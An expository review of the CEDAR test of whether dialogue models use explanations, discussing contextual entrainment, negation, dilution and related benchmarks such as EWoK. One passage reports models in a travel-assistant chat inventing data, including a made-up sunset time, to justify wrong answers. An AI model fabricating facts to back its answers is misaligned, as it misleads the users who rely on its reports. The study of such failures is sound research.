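Language models tend to repeat what is already in their input. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They asked models simple questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, after inserting an unrelated fact or a single random word. Inserting "Promotion", for example, made the models give that word a higher probability as the answer. Such words had probabilities of roughly 0.00001 to 0.001 without the insertion, which could multiply them by 10 to 100.

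Liu and Chu (2026) found the same effect for whole sentences in 26 models in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*. As in CEDAR, they averaged log-probabilities over tokens. When an opinion statement was already in the prompt, the smallest Qwen3 model gave the statement's tokens about 50 times their usual probability, on geometric average. For the largest, with 32 billion parameters, the factor was still about 29.

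Copying can also override what a model knows. Llama-3.1-8B answered 79 percent of Liu and Chu's factual questions correctly without added context, but 22 percent after a false statement such as "Tokyo is part of France".

A model can copy from most of CEDAR's explanations, since they end with part of the reply or a rephrasing of it. In the house example, the valid, swapped, negated and incorrect explanations all contain "I am so happy". If copying raises the reply's probability by the same factor after E and after E′, it cancels out of ΔNLL and can't cause a failure directly. But it can shrink the measured effect of a good reason, because a probability that is already high has little room to rise. Suppose "happy" has a probability of 0.2, and a good reason doubles the odds. The probability rises to 0.33, and its logarithm rises by 0.51. If copying has already lifted "happy" to 0.9, doubling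 the odds raises it only to 0.95, and the logarithm rises by 0.05. The model responds to the reason just as strongly in both cases, but the measured effect is ten times smaller in the second.

Copying might also produce false passes. In the valid explanation, "I am so happy" comes immediately before the reply, while in the swapped one a clause separates them. A model that copies mostly from recent text would pass the swapped pair without understanding causes.

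In the test's defence, a model can't pass by matching the topic, because both explanations in a swapped pair contain exactly the same words. The reply also has a second sentence, in which the speaker says they knew hiring an estate agent was a good idea. The explanation about the buyer never mentions an agent, so this sentence can reveal more of the model's reasoning than the first.

### What does "does not cause" rule out?

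Negation seems the cleanest of the corruptions because it denies the link outright, but whether it should make the reply less probable depends on how we read the explanation. In the April version, Zhou and colleagues compare the inference probe to modus ponens, the rule of logic that if P is true and P implies Q, then Q is true. Here P is the history, in which the friend has found a buyer, the explanation supplies the rule that P implies Q, and Q is the reply. But a reader could equally take the explanation as a report of what has happened.

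| Explanation | As a rule | As a report |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Finding a buyer makes the speaker happy, so the reply follows | There is a buyer, and the speaker is happy about it |
| Swapped | Being happy brings a buyer, so the reply doesn't follow | There is a buyer, and the speaker is happy |
| Negated | Finding a buyer doesn't make the speaker happy, so the reply doesn't follow | There is a buyer, and the speaker is happy for some other reason |
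| Incorrect | Being in a house makes the speaker happy, and the history doesn't place the speaker in one | The speaker is in a house and is happy about it |

As rules, the four sentences divide the way CEDAR needs them to. Even so, a reply can be likely without following from the rule in the prompt, because the ideal reader also knows that sellers welcome buyers. The swapped rule actually supports the reply. If being happy always led to finding a buyer, then

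P(happy | buyer) = P(happy) / P(buyer)

which can never be lower than P(happy). Learning that there is a buyer would be evidence of happiness, though not proof.

Read as reports, all four sentences state that the speaker is happy. Even the negated explanation does, just as someone who says "The rain isn't why I'm late" has admitted to being late. An ideal reader who takes it this way should expect "I'm so happy" about as strongly as one who has read the valid explanation. The inference probe measures how well a sentence predicts the reply, and a bad explanation can still predict it well.

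The best defence is again the second half of the reply. If the speaker were happy for a reason unrelated to the buyer, praising the decision to hire an agent immediately afterwards would be odd. An ideal reader should therefore still favour the valid explanation, though perhaps only slightly, and only in replies that return to the cause.

Even with correct labels, negated pairs partly test whether a model can handle "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a negation. "What is not the capital of Spain?" has many right answers, but Madrid isn't one of them. Eight recent models repeated their original answers in 37 to 71 percent of cases, with about 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more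 confident of it, so better knowledge went with worse handling of the negation.

Yoon and colleagues also looked inside four of the models and found that negation worked mostly by suppressing the original answer and promoting an alternative of the same type. It failed when the suppression was too weak. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) describes a related effect: telling a model not to mention something can make it more likely to do so. Similarly, "does not cause I am so happy" might make a happy reply more likely. A model could fail the negated pair for this reason even if it knew exactly why the seller is pleased.

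### Are the corrupted explanations always wrong?

In April 2021, Zhou and colleagues showed a person pairs from 20 dialogues and asked which version made more sense. With swapped explanations, the person chose the valid one 75 percent of the time in the attribution format and 80 percent in the inference format. For negated and incorrect explanations, the rate was 95 to 100 percent.

Some explanations still make sense when their two halves are swapped. In one candidate from the house example, having an agent enables the speaker to know that hiring one was a good idea. In the swapped version, knowing that an agent was a good idea led the speaker to have one, which is arguably the better explanation. In another dialogue, the valid explanation is "my friend is insecure causes I hope he changes." The swapped version is also plausible, because a friend who senses that someone hopes he will change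 might well become insecure.

With only 20 dialogues, the person's underlying accuracy on swapped pairs could be anywhere from a little over one half to nearly 0.9. The near-perfect human scores in the November version suggest a smaller problem, perhaps because three people had to approve each valid explanation. But that check covered the original sentences, not the swapped ones.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) built cleaner swaps in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, using pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". People's ratings favoured the sensible version in every pair, and language models with seven billion parameters gave it the higher probability in 93 to 97 percent of them. When both versions were possible, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", people's ratings still favoured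 the expected version in 95 percent of pairs, but the models did so in only 71 to 82 percent. A low score on swapped pairs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the swapped versions describe something impossible or merely unlikely.

The "incorrect" explanations raise another doubt, because Zhou and colleagues don't say which of the three criteria a rejected candidate had to fail. The trivial candidate in the house example gives the right reason and then includes the entire reply. If a sentence like that were used as E′, it would make the reply far more probable than the valid explanation does, and any sensible reader would fail the test on that pair.

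The published pass rates limit how often this could happen. In the November version, 37 percent of candidates passed as plausible and 26 percent passed on all three criteria, so at most 11 percent were plausible but rejected on other grounds. That is about 15 percent of rejected candidates. In the April version the limit is about 7 percent. Some doubtful cases could fall outside the November limit, because a candidate still failed if only two of the three judges found it plausible.

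Labelling errors of this size can't explain DialoGPT's score. If 7 percent of the April "incorrect" pairs were mislabelled, a perfect model that failed all of them would still score 0.93, but DialoGPT scored 0.49. The incorrect explanations also avoid the problems with "not" and with reversible causes, so this is the strongest logical result against DialoGPT, even after allowing for redundancy and copying.

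### One word among fifteen

If a reason affects only one word of a reply, a score for the whole reply can miss the effect. Kauf and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 100 short scenarios from an earlier psychology experiment. One target sentence, "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail," makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween" but not after "Anna was definitely a very cute child." A control version of the scenario is about a real bird.

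They tested three families of models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT, all with seven billion parameters. Each came as a base model and in a version with further training to follow instructions. The researchers made three comparisons:

- General plausibility: with no context, is the sentence about the bird more probable than the one about the girl?
- Context-dependent plausibility: is the sentence about the girl more probable after the costume than with no context?
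- Context sensitivity: is the sentence about the girl more probable after the costume than after the cute child?

They made every comparison twice, once for the key word ("beak") and once for the whole sentence. The table shows the share of items each model passed.

| Model | Key word: general | Key word: context-dependent | Key word: sensitivity | Sentence: general | Sentence: context-dependent | Sentence: sensitivity |
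|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Falcon, base | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Falcon, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| MPT, base | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| MPT, instruction-tuned | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

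The context sensitivity test has the same form as CEDAR's inference probe, with one fixed text after two different contexts. The models passed on 90 to 99 percent of items at the key word, but on only 76 to 84 percent over the whole sentence.

The later words account for much of the gap. "Beak" is surprising after the sentence about Anna, but it then becomes part of the context, so a yellow tail later in the sentence is no longer surprising. Kauf and colleagues found that the models readjusted quickly, and sometimes gave the later words a higher probability after the unhelpful context than after the one about the costume.

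The Mistral and MPT results also show that irrelevant context can help. For these models, the costume raised the probability of the whole sentence on every item, but the sentence about Anna raised it even more on 16 to 24 percent of items. Evidently, a sentence before the target made the target easier to predict, whatever that sentence was about.

The same could happen in the house example. Suppose the reply has 15 tokens, and "happy" has a probability of 0.4 after the valid explanation and 0.1 after the corrupted one. That fourfold difference adds 1.39 to the total log-probability difference, or 0.09 to the average per token. If the other 14 tokens are each 11 percent more probable after the corrupted explanation, they contribute −1.46 to the total. ΔNLL is then slightly below zero, so the model fails the test even though the valid explanation made the key word, "happy", much more probable.

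Dilution is a risk for all three logical corruptions, because a small change in the sentence may affect only a word or two of the reply. It is less of a risk for gibberish, which can affect the whole reply.

Whole-reply scores have the advantage that nobody has to decide in advance which word should change. They also still contain plenty of information. The lowest whole-sentence score in Kauf and colleagues' experiment, 0.76, is well above DialoGPT's average of 0.61 on logical corruptions. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different models and materials, and Kauf and colleagues' contexts were ordinary English. But it suggests that dilution alone wouldn't reduce a capable model's score to chance.

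### Other ways to say the same thing

The attribution probe has a further problem because it scores the explanation itself, and different wordings of one idea compete for probability, as the example of the bar that closed at 3 AM showed. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface-form competition.

CEDAR's explanations are an extreme case. Asked "Why?", a model that understood the house sale might assign high probability to a reply like "Because we've been trying to sell for months!" It would assign almost none to the stiff sentence "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy." Comparing that sentence with a corrupted version may then show only which of two very unlikely sentences is worded less strangely. This problem can affect every kind of corruption.

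Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition from other wordings can't change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. If a model gives one option a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other wordings. Even if all of that belonged to the second option, it would reach 0.45, and the model's choice would be the same. In the attribution probe, by contrast, a ten-token explanation with an average NLL of 3 per token has a probability of about one in ten trillion. Nearly all the probability lies on other text, so the calculation can't rule out that competition affects the result.

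A model that fails might still fail if researchers removed the competition. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the options in the prompt made models put much more probability on them but substantially reduced accuracy for some models, including OPT 30B.

The inference probe largely avoids this problem because it always scores the same reply. A milder problem is that this reply competes with other sensible ones. Once a model has understood that the speaker badly wants to sell, it might assign more probability to "How much are they offering?" and less to the reply the person actually gave. Averaging over many dialogues is the best protection, since a good reason should make the real reply more likely in most cases.

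### A better version of the test

Most of these difficulties come from the wording of CEDAR's sentences, so different sentences could avoid them. The second friend in the original dialogue is called Casey. A revised version could omit the remark about the lucky day, which gives away that the news is good, and have the friend deliver one of two pieces of news. A plain statement of Casey's relation to the house would then come before the reply, which is always "Oh, I'm so…", followed by "happy" or "worried".

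| News | "Casey is the owner of the house" | "Casey is the tenant of the house" |
|---|---|---|
| "I found a buyer for the house" | happy | worried |
| "The buyer for the house pulled out" | worried | happy |

The two background sentences differ by one word, and neither contains "not" or any word that distinguishes the two replies. They are also ordinary English, which reduces the problem of unfamiliar input. Redundancy is less of a problem too, because one of the two sentences contradicts whichever role a model assumes Casey has, so they can't both be redundant to a model that already understands the situation.

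Crossing the replies with the backgrounds, as EWoK does, controls for a background sentence that makes every reply less probable. Crossing them with the news as well controls for word association, because a model that links owners with happiness and tenants with worry gets the top row right and the bottom row wrong.

For each piece of news, the score uses only the key word. For the news that there is a buyer, it is

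D = ln [P(happy | owner) / P(happy | tenant)] + ln [P(worried | tenant) / P(worried | owner)]

and for the other piece of news the two words change places. Both terms should be positive. Two further conditions serve as baselines, one with no background sentence and one with an irrelevant sentence of the same shape. Here is how the results might look for a model that understands the situation, again with invented probabilities:

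| Background, after the news of a buyer | happy | worried |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| "Casey is the driver of the bus" | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| "Casey is the owner of the house" | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| "Casey is the tenant of the house" | 0.08 | 0.12 |

D is ln 3 + ln 6, or about 2.9. The owner sentence changes little compared with no background, which suggests that the model had already assumed Casey was the owner. The tenant sentence cuts the probability of "happy" by more than half and makes "worried" four times as likely, which shows that the model does use the explanation. The small gain from the owner sentence might, on its own, look like a failure to use it.

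Each item involves four comparisons, two for each piece of news. A model that guessed independently on all four would get them all right one time in 16. But the guesses for "happy" and "worried" are likely to be correlated, so the chance rate could be as high as one in four. Researchers would need to estimate the actual rate, for example by shuffling the background sentences between items.

People would have to write the items and confirm which reply fits each case. They would also have to choose the key words before anyone ran a model, or researchers might pick whichever word's probability happened to change. Kauf and colleagues' 100 scenarios suggest that this work is manageable. Whole-reply scores would still be worth reporting, in case the effect appears in words other than the chosen one.

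This design tests whether a model can use an unstated fact, but not whether it can tell a cause from an effect. A separate set of swapped pairs could test that, as long as people first agreed that every swap was as absurd as a laptop buying a teacher.

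## Do later language models tell a fitting context from an unfitting one?

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of CEDAR on current models. The closest tests each leave out part of what the inference probe was meant to measure. Some score the same sentence after two contexts but don't use conversations. Others involve reasons and conversations but record a model's answers instead of its probabilities.

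### Two contexts crossed with two sentences

EWoK, the 2024 dataset that pairs two contexts with two target sentences, comes closest in form. Ivanova and colleagues wrote templates in 11 areas of everyday knowledge, from social relations to the behaviour of materials, and filled them with names and objects to produce 4,374 items. One template is about employment. With two names filled in, its contexts are "Ali pays salary to Chao" and "Chao pays salary to Ali", and its targets are "Ali is Chao's boss" and "Chao is Ali's boss". The score is the total log-probability of each target after each context. Here are some invented values:

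| Target | After "Ali pays salary to Chao" | After "Chao pays salary to Ali" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ali is Chao's boss" | −8.0 | −9.2 | Right |
| "Chao is Ali's boss" | −9.5 | −9.9 | Wrong |

Each target should be more probable after the context that fits it. This model gets the first row right and the second wrong, so it scores half a point. It assigns "Ali is Chao's boss" a higher probability than the other target in both columns, but this doesn't affect the score because the test compares probabilities only within each row. A model that assigns every target a higher probability after the first context, regardless of meaning, also scores half a point, which is the chance level.

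Each row has the same form as CEDAR's inference probe, with one fixed text after two contexts. The two contexts also contain exactly the same words, as in a swapped explanation. A model could still pass this item by expecting the second sentence to mention the names in the same order as the first. That shortcut fails on another template, where the order reverses. If someone likes the ball less than the crate, the fitting target is that they prefer the crate to the ball.

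EWoK should be easier than CEDAR. Its contexts are plain statements in ordinary English, and its targets are short descriptions of the same situation. The targets aren't replies, and the contexts don't explain why someone spoke. A good score shows that a model can use a stated fact to predict a related one, which is necessary but not sufficient for following the house example.

Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 models with public weights, from 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The best, an instruction-tuned version of Falcon with 40 billion parameters, scored 0.80, and people scored 0.95. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, scored 0.66. The averages hide large differences between areas:

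| Area | Average of the models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Social relations | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Physical dynamics | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Agent properties | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Spatial relations | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The models did best on social interactions, but this may be weak evidence about dialogue because word association might explain much of the result. In a sample template from that area, one person is polite or rude towards another, and the targets are that the first person is respecting or insulting the second. "Polite" and "respecting" tend to occur near each other. The house example depends on what a speaker wants, which is closer to agent properties, the area that includes likes and preferences. The average model scored only 0.68 in that area.

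### What else moved the scores

To test how much word association could achieve, Ivanova and colleagues tried word2vec, an older method that represents each word as a list of numbers so that related words have similar lists. They added up the lists for each sentence and checked which context was closer to the target. This scored only 0.39 overall. The score could fall below 0.5 because swapping two names leaves the sum unchanged, and ties counted as wrong. The language models were clearly doing more than word association, but they tended to do well where word2vec did, a pattern people did not show.

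Longer items were slightly harder for the models, and items with more common words were slightly easier. Ivanova and colleagues found the effect of common words only after controlling for the area being tested. Without that control, the effect seemed to be reversed, because the two hardest areas, physical and spatial relations, use the most common words. Based on their estimates, for a model with an accuracy of around 0.75, a typical difference in word frequency changes accuracy by about one percentage point, and a typical difference in length changes it by less than one.

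It mattered more whether the context stated the tested concept directly or only implied it, and implied concepts were harder. We would expect this if unstated links are difficult for models, though EWoK's indirect items are still much more explicit than a real conversation.

Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. It raised the larger Falcon model's score from 0.78 to 0.80 and lowered the smaller one's by less than 0.01, leaving it at about 0.72. Size helped modestly, with Llama 3 scoring 0.75 at 8 billion parameters and 0.78 at 70 billion. Such small differences are hard to interpret because changing only the names and objects moved the score of one small model, phi-2, between 0.70 and 0.77.

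All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't infer from their scores how a model from late 2026 would do.

### Scoring a sentence or asking about it

EWoK also compared log-probabilities with models' answers to two kinds of question. In one, a model rated from 1 to 5 how much sense a context and target made together. In the other, given both contexts and one target, it chose the context that made more sense. The researchers included two worked examples in each prompt and allowed only valid numbers as answers, which was the most favourable setup they found.

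Log-probabilities gave better results for nearly every model. Many models answered with the same number whatever the item was. The usual scoring gave half a point for such ties, which hid the problem. When Ivanova and colleagues counted ties in the ratings as wrong, the results fell sharply:

| Model | Log-probabilities | Ratings, with ties counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.59 |
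| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Falcon, 40 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| MPT, 7 billion | 0.73 | 0.02 |

The second column is a harsh measure, because a five-point scale produces many ties and log-probabilities produce almost none. But MPT plainly had information about which sentences fitted which contexts, and its ratings barely reflected it. This may be because a model has to understand the instructions and the scale, as well as the situation, to answer the question. The gap was larger for smaller models, which is consistent with this explanation. Current chat models follow instructions far better than MPT did, so the advantage of log-probabilities may have shrunk or disappeared.

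People's score of 0.95 comes from ratings and the models' 0.80 comes from probabilities, so the comparison mixes two methods. In a pilot study, though, people's ratings agreed closely with their choices. The 1,262 participants in the main study also made some mistakes. If a bakery is north of Chao and Chao turns around, the bakery is still to the north, but many people accepted that it was now to the south.

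### A likelihood test from 2026

Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, tested a more recent model on 40 ambiguous Turkish sentences, using average log-probability per token, the same kind of score as CEDAR's. One sentence is about the bodyguard of a fashion model "who ran away from reporters". The Turkish grammar allows either the bodyguard or the fashion model to be the one who ran, but fashion models have more reason to avoid reporters.

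Native speakers read each sentence and chose who had done the action. Karakaş excluded people who answered unusually fast or slowly, and the choices of the remaining 86 shifted strongly towards the more plausible reading. To test the language models, Karakaş compared the probabilities of two short continuations, each of which fitted only one reading, and took the more probable one as the model's choice. Plausibility had a weak, unstable or even reversed effect across the three models. The largest model was a 2025 version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are used for each token.

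This is some evidence, though limited, that the problem persisted after the models of 2021. Like the attribution probe, the test compares two different continuations of the same sentence, so one may be more probable because of its wording. There were also only 20 sentences favouring each reading. If a model chooses each reading about half the time, the difference between two groups of 20 has a standard error of about 0.16, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect of plausibility. A model that is weak at Turkish grammar could also fail even if it has learned plenty about celebrities and reporters.

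### Reasons that contain the answer

CEDAR inserts a reason and checks whether it changes a reply's probability. Several recent studies instead check whether an inserted reason changes a model's answer, which can be done with any chat model.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) uses GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems with written solutions. Researchers often damage parts of such a solution to find out which steps a model relies on. But many of the solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and Garcia suspected that models were simply taking the answer from that line. The main experiment varied the working and the final line separately and recorded how often the model gave the right answer.

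| Working | Final line | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Corrupted | Correct | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Corrupting the working barely affected accuracy when the final line was right, but a wrong final line usually led both models to a wrong answer, even when every step above it was correct. Correct working still helped the smaller model when the final line was wrong, raising its accuracy from 0.02 to 0.40.

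Corrupting part of a solution can lower a model's accuracy because that part states the answer, rather than because its reasoning is crucial. Corrupting the last third of the solutions cut the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 0.97 to 0.21. After Garcia removed only the answer line, the same corruption reduced accuracy by just 4 points. In a different set of problems, whose solutions don't restate the answer at the end, the first third mattered most. Corrupting it cut the accuracy of another small model, Phi-3-mini, from 0.80 to 0.03.

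Larger models followed the planted answer much less often. Mistral (7 billion parameters) followed it 98 percent of the time, Phi-4 (14 billion) 30 percent, and Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) 1 percent. Size may not explain all of this, because the smaller models in this comparison received a more forcefully worded planted answer than the two larger ones.

A model that follows the last line may still understand arithmetic, since a person asked for the answer to a finished solution might also reasonably look there. But the result strengthens the concern that a model could pass CEDAR's swapped pairs just because the valid explanation ends with the reply's words. Keeping those words out of both explanations would remove this problem.

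### Reasons that persuade

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) stayed closer to common sense. It took 100 questions from two datasets, one of them SocialIQA, the source of the situations in CEDAR's companion study. For each question it kept the correct answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against each answer. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom" is that it's private and quiet, and the argument against is that many people share one.

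People and 17 models then rated each answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The ratings without an argument came from an earlier study for people, and from the same prompts for the models. These are the averages for the SocialIQA questions:

| Answer | Raters | No argument | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | People | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.72 |
| Correct | OpenAI models | 3.99 | 4.25 | 2.28 |
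| Correct | Other models | 3.52 | 3.94 | 2.42 |
| Wrong | People | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 |
| Wrong | OpenAI models | 2.26 | 3.14 | 1.52 |
| Wrong | Other models | 2.44 | 3.26 | 1.99 |

Reasons clearly change these models' judgements in the expected direction, whereas a different reason often made no consistent difference to CEDAR's models. But arguments for wrong answers also raised the OpenAI models' ratings by 0.88, about twice the rise for people. Because bad reasons can also change a model's judgement, a test needs bad reasons that are as fluent and persuasive as the good ones, and CEDAR's rule-based corruptions are neither fluent nor persuasive.

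People rated correct answers slightly lower when they saw an argument in favour. Palta and colleagues suggest that Grice's maxim of quantity may be responsible. If someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers may suspect that it isn't so obvious. The ratings without an argument came from different people, which could also explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, it supports the worry that stating an obvious reason can make a sensible reply less likely, even for a reader who understands everything.

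The ratings also illustrate what can be missed without the condition that CEDAR lacks. People rated correct answers 1.12 points higher with a supporting argument than with an opposing one, but the first column shows that the opposing argument produced the whole difference, as in Zhang and Wu's experiment.

### Irrelevant text, and writing the reason

Irrelevant text can also change a model's answer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. The passage didn't change the correct answer, but it lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Models that reason at length before answering lost about as much accuracy as models that can't. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not detectably reduce the loss caused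 by the passage.

Economics problems are hard enough that a distraction can cause a calculation error, while small talk such as "I'm so happy" requires no calculation. Still, the size of the effect is a reason to include an irrelevant sentence as a baseline in tests like CEDAR's.

A harder task is to have the model write the reason itself. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) gave models statements that seem to contradict each other and asked for an explanation under which both could be true. In the house example, the tenant might be delighted that the landlord has found a buyer. To reconcile the delight with the sale, an explanation would have to supply a missing fact, perhaps that the tenant has been trying to get out of the lease.

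Most of the 13 models could write an explanation that was coherent with what came before, but far fewer could write one that also resolved the conflict. The only models to exceed a 55 percent success rate were three versions of GPT-5.6, which did so when they reasoned before answering. Qwen3.5-27B came closest, at 54 percent, followed by the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 47 percent. Eight of the models wrote slightly less coherent explanations when they reasoned first. Another language model judged the explanations, and two of the researchers checked 104 of them by hand.

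This task has an advantage over CEDAR's because a model can't succeed by spotting a clumsy sentence. It also demands more, since a person might understand a reason when told it and still struggle to think of one.

### Common sense inside a conversation

Unlike these tests, CRoW includes conversations. For its dialogue task, workers changed a few words of a reply so that it violated common sense. Ismayilzada and colleagues showed models one reply at a time and asked whether it was suitable. Across CRoW's six tasks, only one of which is dialogue, the best of 13 systems scored about 18 percent below people. The systems included GPT-4, so this result was close to the best available in 2023.

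CRoW also has a stricter score, which gives credit for a situation only if the model judges every version of it correctly. On that score the best system was about 37 percent below people. A stricter score inevitably widens the gap somewhat, because CRoW's dialogues have about three replies each, and a model that is right 90 percent of the time on each reply, independently, gets all three right only 73 percent of the time. But the stricter score is closer to what we usually mean by understanding a situation. Someone who accepts both that a friend is celebrating a promotion and that the same friend is celebrating being fired hasn't followed the conversation.

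More recent evidence suggests that being in a conversation makes reasoning harder for models. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, wrote 800 travel problems in two forms. In one, a model receives the data and a question. In the other, the same question comes at the end of a chat in which the model has acted as a travel assistant and looked up information.

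One user wants the last train that will reach London before sunset, which the instructions say is at 7:57 pm. Given the problem alone, a model correctly chose the 5:59 pm departure. In the chat, it recommended a train that leaves at 7:59 pm, after sunset, and arrives at 9:27 pm. It also made up a sunset time of 9:20 pm, which is still before the train arrives.

Most of the eight models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 on the isolated problems. All eight date from 2025, and they included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Scores in the chat were substantially lower, and the gap was significant even for the larger models. Kartáč and colleagues then changed one feature at a time to find the cause:

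- Splitting the isolated problem over several turns lowered scores, and merging the chat into a single turn raised them. This was the most important factor.
- Removing the search tools often helped, but not enough to close the gap.
- Adding the instructions for the assistant's role to the isolated problem harmed about half of the models.
- Telling the model to take more time when a question needed reasoning helped some models, but a large gap remained.

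The models also wrote shorter answers in the chat, even when nobody had asked them to be brief. They tended to answer first and justify the answer afterwards, sometimes with invented data. In other cases they made rough guesses, for example by using street names to decide which of two places was further south even though they had the exact coordinates.

These problems require arithmetic and reasoning about times and directions, and the input contains most of the necessary facts, so they are a poor measure of whether a model understands why a seller is pleased. Models that reason privately before replying might also avoid some of the errors, but Kartáč and colleagues considered them too slow and costly for this use and didn't focus on them. The study is still relevant to CEDAR because it found that a model can have an ability and not apply it in conversation. A good score on EWoK's isolated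 sentences therefore wouldn't guarantee that a model uses the same knowledge when it replies.

### Which models allow a likelihood test?

If a model's weights are public, anyone can compute the probability it assigns to any text. All the likelihood scores in EWoK and in Karakaş's study come from such models. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 also have public weights, so researchers could run both of CEDAR's probes on them.

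Researchers who test a closed model depend on what the company's interface returns. The study of contradictions, for example, had to use OpenAI's interface to test GPT-5.6. Some interfaces may return probabilities for the tokens the model writes, but the inference probe needs the probability of a reply that a person wrote. A test with a single key word would be easier to run. If the interface lets a researcher start the reply with "Oh, I'm so" and returns the probabilities of the next token, the researcher can compare "happy" and "worried" directly.

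Models that reason before replying raise a further difficulty. Their reply depends on the reasoning, z, which can be different each time. The probability of the reply is then an average over every possible piece of reasoning:

P(R | H, E) = Σ P(z | H, E) × P(R | H, E, z)

Nobody can list all the reasoning a model might produce before a reply. A researcher with access to the model's weights could instead sample some reasoning, score the reply after each sample and average the probabilities. Scoring the reply with reasoning switched off is simpler, but people may not use the model that way.

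When a model's probabilities are not available, researchers can sample many replies after each explanation and count how many express pleasure. With 200 replies per explanation, the difference between two explanations in the share of pleased replies has a standard error of at most 0.05, so a gap of 15 percentage points would be clear. This method can estimate how likely a kind of reply is, but not an exact reply. For example, a 15-token reply with an average NLL of 2 has a probability of about one in ten trillion, so it would almost certainly never appear in the sample.

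Asking the model which explanation makes more sense is even simpler and a reasonable replacement for the attribution probe. It also avoids one of the probe's problems, because a model can choose the correct explanation when stiff wording makes the model unlikely to generate it.

Asking a model which reason fits can't replace the inference probe, which measures whether a reason affects what the model would say next. A model might always choose "I found a buyer for the house" over "I am in a house" when asked, yet give the happy reply the same probability after both. The smaller models tested in EWoK had the opposite problem, since their probabilities reflected knowledge that their answers did not. Researchers who can get both measurements should report both for the same items.

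## Can the same probability be used to select or train explanations?

CEDAR's inference probe starts with explanations that people have approved and uses the reply's probability, P(R | E, H), to judge the model. Researchers can also trust the model and use this probability to judge explanations. If good explanations raise the probability, a system could generate many candidates and keep the ones that raise it, or reward a model for writing them.

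Explanations selected or trained this way can only be as good as the model that scores them. DialoGPT did no better than chance at telling the actual reason for a reply from a wrong one, so its probabilities would be useless for choosing between them. Even with a much better model, a text can make a reply easier to predict without being the reason for it.

### Training a model to state its common sense

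Before CEDAR, several of its researchers worked with Zhou and colleagues on *Think Before You Speak*, which trained DialoGPT to write a statement of common sense, I, and then a reply, R, based on it. One model learns both P(I | H) and P(R | H, I), where H also includes any statements attached to earlier turns. Training minimises the NLL of example statements and replies, so the model learns to imitate the examples and isn't rewarded for finding a statement that helps.

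The examples came from 31,000 dialogues (159,000 turns) in the same four datasets as CEDAR. A program matched the dialogues with ConceptNet, accepting a link between two concepts if one appeared in a turn and the other in the next turn. For example, if someone needs flowers for his wife and the reply suggests red roses, the matching statement is "rose is a type of flower". About a third of the turns received a statement.

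Under this rule, every training statement contains a word from the reply it accompanies. The reply isn't available at test time, so the model has to predict a useful link from the dialogue history. Even a good prediction may not give a reason, since the fact that a rose is a flower doesn't explain why someone would suggest roses for a wife.

The main baseline was DialoGPT fine-tuned on all 159,000 turns without statements. On GRADE, an automatic measure of coherence, the new model scored 0.739 and the baseline 0.704. People compared the two models' replies to 300 test dialogues and found the new model's replies more informative, more specific and more in line with common sense, but no better in grammar, coherence or engagement.

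Zhou and colleagues count it as an advantage that their model needed less training data. However, the matching rule was also used to select that data, keeping replies that contained a word closely linked to the previous turn. Training on such replies might make a model's output more specific even without the statements. DialoGPT fine-tuned on the same subset, without the statements, would be a fairer comparison.

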